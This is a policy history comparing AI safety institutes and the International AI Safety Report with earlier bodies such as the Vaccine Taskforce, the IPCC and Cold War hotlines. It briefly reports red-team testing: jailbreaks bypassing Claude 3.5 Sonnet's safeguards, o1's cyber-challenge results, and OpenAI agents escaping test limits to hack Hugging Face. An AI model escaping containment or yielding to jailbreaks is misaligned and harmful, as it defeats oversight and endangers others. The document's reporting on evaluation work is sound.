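The British government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in spring 2020 to secure vaccines still in development. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it and reported directly to the prime minister. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute its success to measurable aims, a ring-fenced budget with fast ministerial approval, and a willingness to make bets that might fail.

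Ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a precedent while they were still designing the AI body. In April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". It would have an expert chair and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named Hogarth, an investor like the Vaccine Taskforce's chair, and said he would have "the same agility and delegated authority". The Vaccine Taskforce counts as a model because these statements name particular features of it.

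The team recruited quickly. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had three years of it. Eleven weeks later the team, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, had more than 50 years of such experience combined (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By October the total was 150 years, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Few government offices hire specialists at that rate, though combined years of experience is an odd way to measure a team. The director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

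Other features of the Vaccine Taskforce did not carry over. The AI taskforce's spending went through the ordinary Treasury controls, and the taskforce had no target as easy to count as vaccine doses. Its job also changed. The April announcement was largely about adoption, with money for computing infrastructure and for AI in public services. That work is much closer to buying vaccines than model testing is. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce kept its safety research when it became the AI Safety Institute in November, while the department took over the search for public-sector uses. The institute therefore kept the Vaccine Taskforce's way of working but no longer did the work most similar to buying vaccines.

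The precedent remains popular in the UK government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, created another AI Taskforce to promote growth and adoption, and the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* again cited the vaccine unit. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs the new taskforce, and Ilott runs it.

### Washington and the standards agency

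The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began as the National Bureau of Standards, which Congress founded to give American science and industry reliable units of measurement. It is part of the Commerce Department and is not a regulator. Companies generally follow its standards because customers expect them to or because another agency has written the standards into a rule.

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told NIST to develop guidelines for testing AI. The White House then announced an AI Safety Institute inside the agency, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* records. NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January. Its facial recognition tests look like a forerunner of the institute's work. Since 2000, developers have submitted their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on images the developers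 have not seen and publishes the scores.

The institute has worked in a similar way. In February 2025 it signed a cooperative research agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and companies, with the data company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, a chemistry test of 600 questions. Scale ran it on about 30 models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The questions are secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. NIST not only housed the institute but also gave it a precedent to follow, by supplying the type of contract and a familiar method.

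### Testing one model

Before the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested the model, which was trained to reason at length before answering. They depended on the company for access. Leading developers had promised the British taskforce early or priority access in June 2023, and almost eight months into its work, the AI Safety Institute reported that testing under such access had begun. The American institute had signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which also provided for feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements.

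The testers next chose which dangers to look for, and with o1 they examined cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They picked several existing models for comparison. For the cyber tests, they gave o1 software tools and a series of vulnerable computer systems, each containing a hidden piece of text. The model had to break in and find the text, running commands and adjusting its plan as it went.

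o1 solved 18 of the American institute's 40 cyber challenges (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). Three of o1's successes were cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The British institute used a different set of 47 challenges, and o1 trailed the best comparison model at the level the institute called "cybersecurity apprentice", solving 36% against 46%.

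A set of 40 challenges is also small. If they were a random sample of similar problems, a score of 45% would be consistent with a true success rate of about 30% to 60%. o1 often made errors when using the tools, and the testers had to adapt their software to help it recover. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better. It is generally harder to show with such tests that a model can't do something than that it can.

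The two institutes had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and in that test they also tried to bypass the model's built-in safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks succeeded in most cases. Anthropic had released the model in October, and the institutes published this result in November. The report on o1 also came out after that model's release, so neither report could inform the public beforehand.

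### No power to stop a release

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated from the start that the institute would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute cannot license or block a model, and it has no legal right to see one.

Events in 2026 exposed the last of these gaps. In June President Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users, including the British institute, for about three weeks. By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House, rather than the testing centre at NIST, was thus exercising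 something like the power to block a model.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The administration dropped the request after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

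The Vaccine Taskforce faced a similar danger in early 2021, when the European Union introduced export controls on vaccines, but it had contracts for its doses and had spread its orders across several manufacturers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI institute can rely only on the companies' goodwill. Most of the companies that matter to it are American.

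A law could give the institute a right of access, though an American order to withhold a model would still put a developer in an awkward position. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wrote after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

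### Other countries' institutes

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Each institute's main work was testing, and none could regulate. The paper also records objections that the institutes might duplicate the work of standards organisations and grow too close to the companies whose systems they test.

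Later institutes mostly follow the same pattern with less money. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| Body | Host | Resources | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, previously the science department | About eight times the American budget | None |
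| United States | NIST | $10 million a year | None |
| Canada | Federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | None |
| South Korea | State electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, many on other tasks | Can demand information, test models and have them restricted or withdrawn; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

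The American figures come from an Associated Press investigation that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Canada budgeted nearly as much per year as the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, so the size of the local industry evidently does not determine the size of the institute. Britain's lead is probably due in good part to its early start and the political attention that came with the taskforce.

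### The network, the metre and the banks

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member. The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn how small differences in method changed the results. The second tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. It also showed that people had to check the scores when one AI model graded another's answers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents.

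National measurement laboratories have done something very similar for decades. Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris in 1875 and created an international bureau to look after the standard metre and kilogram. Today each country's laboratory takes part in comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same object and publish their results and uncertainties. Under a 1999 arrangement, laboratories that do this successfully recognise one another's certificates, so a manufacturer does not need to have an instrument recalibrated abroad.

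This fits the network's technical work well. Mutual recognition would let a company take one set of tests instead of ten, and the institutes already have the beginnings of a common instrument in Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which several others use. The two worlds are also directly linked, since NIST is the American measurement laboratory and its French counterpart takes part in France's AI institute. These links make influence plausible but do not prove it.

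The comparison is weaker for what the tests measure. Unlike the kilogram, which has a fixed, agreed definition, "dangerous cyber capability" has no unit, as the two different rankings of o1 illustrate. A set of questions also loses its value as a test once developers have trained a model on it, so the institutes would have to agree on standards while continually replacing them.

A different comparison is with the Basel Committee, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith used as an example of a successful informal body. Central bank governors set it up in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed and caused losses abroad. Its 1988 accord, which required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, spread to more than 100 countries.

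The Basel Committee could achieve this because its members supervise banks at home and can turn an informal agreement into an order. Most members of the AI network cannot give orders to developers, and they have no equivalent of the 8% capital requirement, a single number that every supervisor can check. If more governments gave their institutes legal powers, Basel would become a useful guide to coordinating them, but at present the Metre Convention is the closer parallel.

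### New names, and some new work

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris summit statement. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This narrowed its scope, since its founding paper had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among its testing priorities, but its research on losing control of AI continued.

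The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test for dangers to national security, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome" regulation of American companies by other governments. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

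The network also changed its name in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and puts measurement first, which suits NIST's traditional role and may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

By late 2026 the two founding institutes were in very different positions. Burnham moved the British one into the Cabinet Office, and in November its directors wrote to him about the latest systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He read from the letter to a parliamentary committee. It warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,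 calls for global action*, 2026).

The American centre had no permanent director in November. It had dismissed one within days of hiring him in April, and his successor left after a few months. It had stopped publishing its test reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

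Critics fear that reporting to the White House will let politics shape the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring influence and money. The British institute has been close to the prime minister from the beginning, and that has been one of its main strengths. A more worrying difference from the British institute is that the American centre no longer publishes, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered a result.

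### Examiners inside the companies

Private evaluators now have some of the deepest access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the non-profit that tracks companies' safety frameworks, had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

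In the United States, a federal agency keeps examiners at the largest national banks all year. They get to know the business and can notice a problem as it develops, which is hard for a tester who has only a few weeks before a release. Embedded evaluators gain the same advantage as these bank examiners.

A bank examiner, however, has a legal right to see the books and works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, while examiners' findings about individual banks are normally confidential. The EU's AI Office has legal powers closer to the examiners', because it can require a developer to give it access to a model and can fine one that refuses.

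## From November 2023: the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's procedures

Besides its testing work, the British institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment commissioned at Bletchley. The report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well people can manage them. Like the IPCC's reports, it does not recommend policies. But it takes months to complete, while the IPCC's reports take years, largely because governments do not have to approve its text.

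### The proposals of October 2023

In the weeks before Bletchley, technology executives revived the idea of a climate-style panel, which Macron had raised in 2018. On 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023). They admired the IPCC for doing no primary research and making no policy proposals, which they thought kept it free of conflicts of interest. Their panel would work "in the same way", under "computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats".

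Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates decide what the reports will cover and approve the summaries for policymakers.

Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller design. The panel would have no regulatory powers, and it would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information. It would go beyond reviewing research by helping to develop benchmarks. Several signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ran or had run AI companies, so a body that informed governments without regulating anyone would have suited them.

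Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also wanted an IPCC-like body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. But James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, called Schmidt's idea a "historic mistake" in *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* and cited criticism of the IPCC's assessments.

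In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said he wanted to "take inspiration from" the IPCC for his own expert panel. The countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate its members, a detail missing from the executives' plan. A week earlier, Suleyman and Schmidt had aimed their article at the same summit, so they may have influenced him, though the dates alone don't show that they did.

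The report's founding documents are evidence that the IPCC was a model for it and not only a justification. In February 2024 the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced guiding principles inspired by best practice in initiatives "such as those of the IPCC". The principles appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which tells writers to consider "scientific, technical, and socio-economic evidence". The IPCC's procedures repeatedly use the same three adjectives in the same order, and both sets of rules require neutrality on policy. The British drafters reused the IPCC's wording, but they followed its principles much more closely than its procedures.

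### How the IPCC produces a report

An IPCC assessment begins with a meeting at which experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, schedule and budget, under procedures the IPCC (2013) has amended several times. Governments start arguing about words at this stage. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the panel, records opposition to terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

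The first volume of the Sixth Assessment, which covers the physical science, shows how much labour is involved. In September 2017 the IPCC asked governments, observer organisations and its own elected scientific leaders to nominate authors, and those leaders selected them in January 2018. The IPCC lists 234 experts from 64 countries. Of these, 198 were lead authors and 36 were review editors, who make sure that authors deal properly with criticism. About two in five came from developing countries or economies in transition.

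These volunteers assessed about 14,000 publications, according to an IPCC infographic. They had to prioritize peer-reviewed research but could also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they checked the quality themselves. They could not use blogs or social media.

Any interested expert could comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments could comment on the second. Governments then commented in writing on the summary in a last round. The IPCC (2024) counts 23,462 comments in the first round, 51,387 in the second and 3,158 in the last, or 78,007 in total. Authors have to answer in writing every comment on the first two drafts, or nearly 380 comments per lead author. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers.

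Finally, government delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. For the 2021 volume they did this online, from 26 July to 6 August. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) called this virtual process unprecedented. Delegates only "accept" the much longer chapters, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each line. Authors advise during the session to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. Afterwards they may have to adjust the chapters to match the summary, and they must list these changes.

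According to *Politics of Approval*, another scholarly chapter, the most visible political struggle within the IPCC takes place in these sessions. Ministers and negotiators later use the approved sentences in speeches and climate talks, so delegates have good reason to fight over them.

### Fixed terms for uncertainty, and a mistake about glaciers

IPCC authors also follow common rules for describing how sure they are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define two scales. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. It is a judgment and does not stand for a percentage. Likelihood does, and authors may use it only when they have enough evidence to estimate a probability:

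| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"About as likely as not" expresses a probability, not a lack of knowledge. If authors cannot estimate a probability or even a level of confidence, they describe the evidence and the agreement separately, for example as "limited evidence, medium agreement". They must explain in the chapter how they reached each judgment, so that a reader can trace it back to the research.

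The IPCC tightened these rules after an error in its 2007 Fourth Assessment, which claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley believed that somebody had misread a UNESCO report that gave the date as 2350. When the mistake became public in early 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the panel worked.

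The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the process successful overall but found serious weaknesses. Authors working to tight schedules did not always consider reviewers' comments carefully. The three groups of authors had each described uncertainty differently, and some authors had claimed "high confidence" for statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. The glacier date came from literature that had not been peer-reviewed, but the council did not want to ban such sources. It asked for clearer and stricter rules on evaluating and flagging them, as Scientific American reported.

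In May 2011 the IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting errors. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which passes it to the scientists in charge. If they and the original authors cannot agree, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who did not work on the chapter. The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided at the time, so nobody can use it to insert newer research or reopen a difference of opinion. The IPCC (2011) made further decisions about its review process that November.

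### How the AI report handles the same steps

The AI report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, has authority over most of the decisions that the IPCC divides among governments and elected scientists. Under the rules of February 2024, he decides the report's scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on the content, including the wording. In practice he shares this control. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the more than 100 experts who contributed to that edition "collectively had full discretion" over its content.

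Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country represented at Bletchley could nominate a member, as could the EU and the UN, and the OECD joined later. The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being written, and its members comment on drafts. When the British government announced the panel, Bengio promised these countries "a hand in its writing", but the rules allow their nominees only to advise.

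If the nominees disagree with the text, the chair tries to find a consensus and then decides. A nominee who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) records that Ireland's nominee did this in the interim report, noting "concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". IPCC authors also have to report scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus. The AI report's rule is broader because a government's nominee can object to the tone of the whole document.

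The writers may cite high-quality preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them. Excluding preprints would leave out important work, because AI researchers often publish this way to share results quickly. But the writers have to judge for themselves whether a preprint is sound, and they can get this wrong, as the glacier mistake shows.

Under the founding rules, writers should state where experts agree, where and why they disagree, and what limits the evidence has. But the rules contain no fixed scale for uncertainty, so a reader cannot know whether "likely" means the same thing in two chapters. They also have no procedure for correcting errors, which matters less for the AI report than it would for the IPCC because a new edition can correct the last one within about a year.

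| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree on an outline | Chair decides |
| Choice of writers | Elected scientists choose, largely from nominations | Chair appoints |
| Sources | Peer-reviewed research has priority | High-quality sources, including preprints |
| Review | Open to any expert; governments join for the second draft | Government nominees comment on drafts, and senior advisers assist |
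| Uncertainty | Fixed terms | No fixed terms in the founding rules |
| Final text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Chair decides; nominees can record dissent |
| Secretariat | Hosted by the World Meteorological Organization | Hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Time needed | Nearly four years for the 2021 volume | About six months for the interim report |

### One finding under both procedures

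A hypothetical finding illustrates the differences. In September 2025, a research team posts a preprint reporting that an AI agent without human help broke into a simulated company network in 12 of 20 attempts.

The AI report's writers could include this result in the February 2026 edition, five months later. If an IPCC-style panel had issued its call for authors at Bletchley and kept to the timetable of the 2021 climate volume, governments would not approve the summary of its first report until September 2027. By then the developer would probably have replaced the tested model several times. Even a rushed process would be slow, since the IPCC's two main rounds of review normally take at least 16 weeks, more than half the time Bengio's team needed for the entire interim report.

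The wording would differ as well. The AI report's writers could give the score and add that real networks have people defending them. IPCC authors would have to grade the evidence, and would call it "limited" if it came from a single study. The IPCC authors might add "high agreement" if other specialists found the result credible. They could not describe a successful attack as "about as likely as not", although 60% falls within that range, because a success rate in a simulation is not the probability that a real attack will succeed.

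Suppose also that a government whose companies build such agents wants the sentence to include "under artificial test conditions". Its nominee to the AI panel can ask for the phrase, and can have a footnote if Bengio refuses. At an IPCC session, the government's delegates can hold up the sentence until someone finds wording they accept. The finding would probably be blander, but every government in the room would have agreed to it, including the one that objected. That government's ministers would find it awkward to dismiss the finding a month later.

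### The editions so far, and the American refusal

The interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a description of it as "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI". The first full edition, with contributions from 100 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates in late 2025, presumably because even a yearly report dates quickly in this field.

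The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes that the report again makes no specific policy recommendations. The report found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing those risks were improving but still insufficient.

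Thirty nations nominated panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but only 29 did so for the 2026 edition. The missing country appears to be the United States, because Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that it had declined to back the new edition. China, the United Kingdom and the European Union continued to support it.

The United States' reasons for refusing are harder to establish, and both possible explanations rest only on timing. Four weeks earlier, the White House had announced that the country would leave the IPCC, so the refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international scientific bodies. Later in February, however, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk, so the administration may have objected more to the report's subject than to international cooperation on AI.

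The refusal did not delay the report or give American officials any control over it. The report still lists researchers at American universities, including Stuart Russell and Daron Acemoglu, as contributors. If it had needed line-by-line approval, the United States could have stayed in the process and weakened or blocked parts of the text. But most of the leading developers are American, and their government can now treat the report as other people's opinion.

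### Speed, independence and government support

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper for the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's Martin School in August 2024, between the interim report and the first full edition. They thought the interim report had achieved a great deal in a short time, but they criticised four features. It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out tools such as facial recognition that already affected many people. It dealt with risks, though many countries cared at least as much about benefits. The countries involved were mostly rich, and Britain had set the procedures alone. It also relied on published sources, although companies keep much of the best information about their systems private.

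Pouget and colleagues accepted that fixing one of these problems could make another worse. A broader report would attract more countries but take longer and give them more to argue about. Closer government involvement would make governments more likely to accept the findings, but it could weaken what the report said. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could do everything, and proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad assessment in which governments took part much as they do in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

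An article on the OECD's AI site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, called this division "the beginnings of a solution". But if the two reports disagree, a government can quote whichever suits it. Pouget and colleagues suggested limiting this risk through formal agreements, joint events and shared experts. Bengio is now one such shared expert, since he also co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The drawback is that two supposedly separate assessments now depend heavily on the same person.

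The case for IPCC-style approval is that governments find it harder to ignore a text they negotiated themselves. Pouget and colleagues credit the resulting political support with carrying the IPCC's findings directly into national and international policies. But that support can fade. American delegates helped approve IPCC summaries for decades, yet a later administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. Slow approval would also be a bigger problem for AI than for climate, because a summary that took years to negotiate would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

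Other precedents fit the AI report's structure better than the IPCC does. The UN has had a scientific committee on radiation since 1955. Governments give it data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would suit a UN body on AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee has only 31 member countries. They also pointed to the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change. The British government commissioned it, as it later did the AI report, and put one prominent expert in charge. No other government had to approve the review, yet the UN drew on it. The founding documents of the AI report mention neither precedent, so there is no reason to call them models, but the Stern Review does suggest that a good report can be influential without formal approval.

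The AI report still has no permanent host. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found one. Pouget and colleagues had considered three candidates. The network of AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge but few members. The OECD had experience producing yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to become an equal partner there. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations worldwide, was the most inclusive, but much of its funding was tied to individual projects.

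In February 2026 the secretariat was still at the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Under the report's rules, the British government cannot rewrite it, but the government could stop hosting the secretariat, and no other organisation has a duty to take over.

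## 2024: United States–China talks and Cold War confidence-building

China attended the Bletchley summit and supported the International AI Safety Report, both times as one of about thirty countries. Its direct talks with the United States came from a separate summit in Woodside, California, two weeks after Bletchley, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials would meet to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone".

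A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk that a misunderstanding leads to conflict, without limiting anyone's weapons. Governments can also warn each other of missile tests, or agree on how their ships should behave when they meet. Such measures are easier to accept than nuclear inspection because no foreign inspector has to enter a secret site. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several, usually after a scare.

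### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers received contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The Soviet ambassador relied on a telegraph messenger and later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

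The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. The line opened ten weeks later. It used teletype rather than voice, so leaders could read a message carefully before replying. A 1971 agreement specified some occasions for using it, including notice of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand.

The Moscow–Washington hotline has a mixed record. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was trying to restrain Israel. But Kosygin also used it to warn of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Neither leader had used the line in the tense weeks before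 the war. Miller still considers a hotline cheap insurance, which seems fair, although leaders can also use it to deliver threats faster.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to practical discussion kept away from political attention.

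The agreement requires ships to keep a safe distance when watching each other and to use recognised international signals. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each navy should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés, and delegations meet every year to review those incidents, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

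The annual meeting went ahead in 1980 despite serious tensions. That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the head of the navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans attended but declined the lavish social programme.

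Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed some of its own practices in return. In 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. Lehman was defending his own service's agreement, but his examples are specific enough to be persuasive. The rules did not prevent every dangerous encounter. In April 2016, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, two Russian attack aircraft made low passes close to the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

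### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987

Three scares in the autumn of 1983 strengthened the case for regular contact below the level of presidents. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. A Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November, Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a real attack.

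Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had proposed centres where the United States and the Soviet Union could manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The agreement of September 1987 was narrower. It put one centre in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defence, mainly to send the notices that other treaties required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

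The centres got plenty of practice at this narrow job. They exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year and later carried more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty. Staff tested the line every two hours. On 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on high alert and a military link at the Pentagon was down, the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

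Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had warned the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the military, and President Boris Yeltsin spent several minutes considering whether to activate the equipment for ordering a nuclear strike. They think a notice to the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is likely, since the centre was inside the defence ministry. They admit there is little public evidence that the centres prevented a war.

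### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a presidential telephone link since 1998 and a defence link since 2008. They added a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, show that Beijing has rarely used such links in a crisis:

| Crisis | American attempt at contact | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton called Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
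| 2001, collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry took 12 hours to answer |
| 2020, Chinese fear of an attack before the US election | General Mark Milley used the defence link | His counterpart took the call |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | No contact |
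| 2023, US shooting down of a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary used the defence link | The defence minister refused the call |

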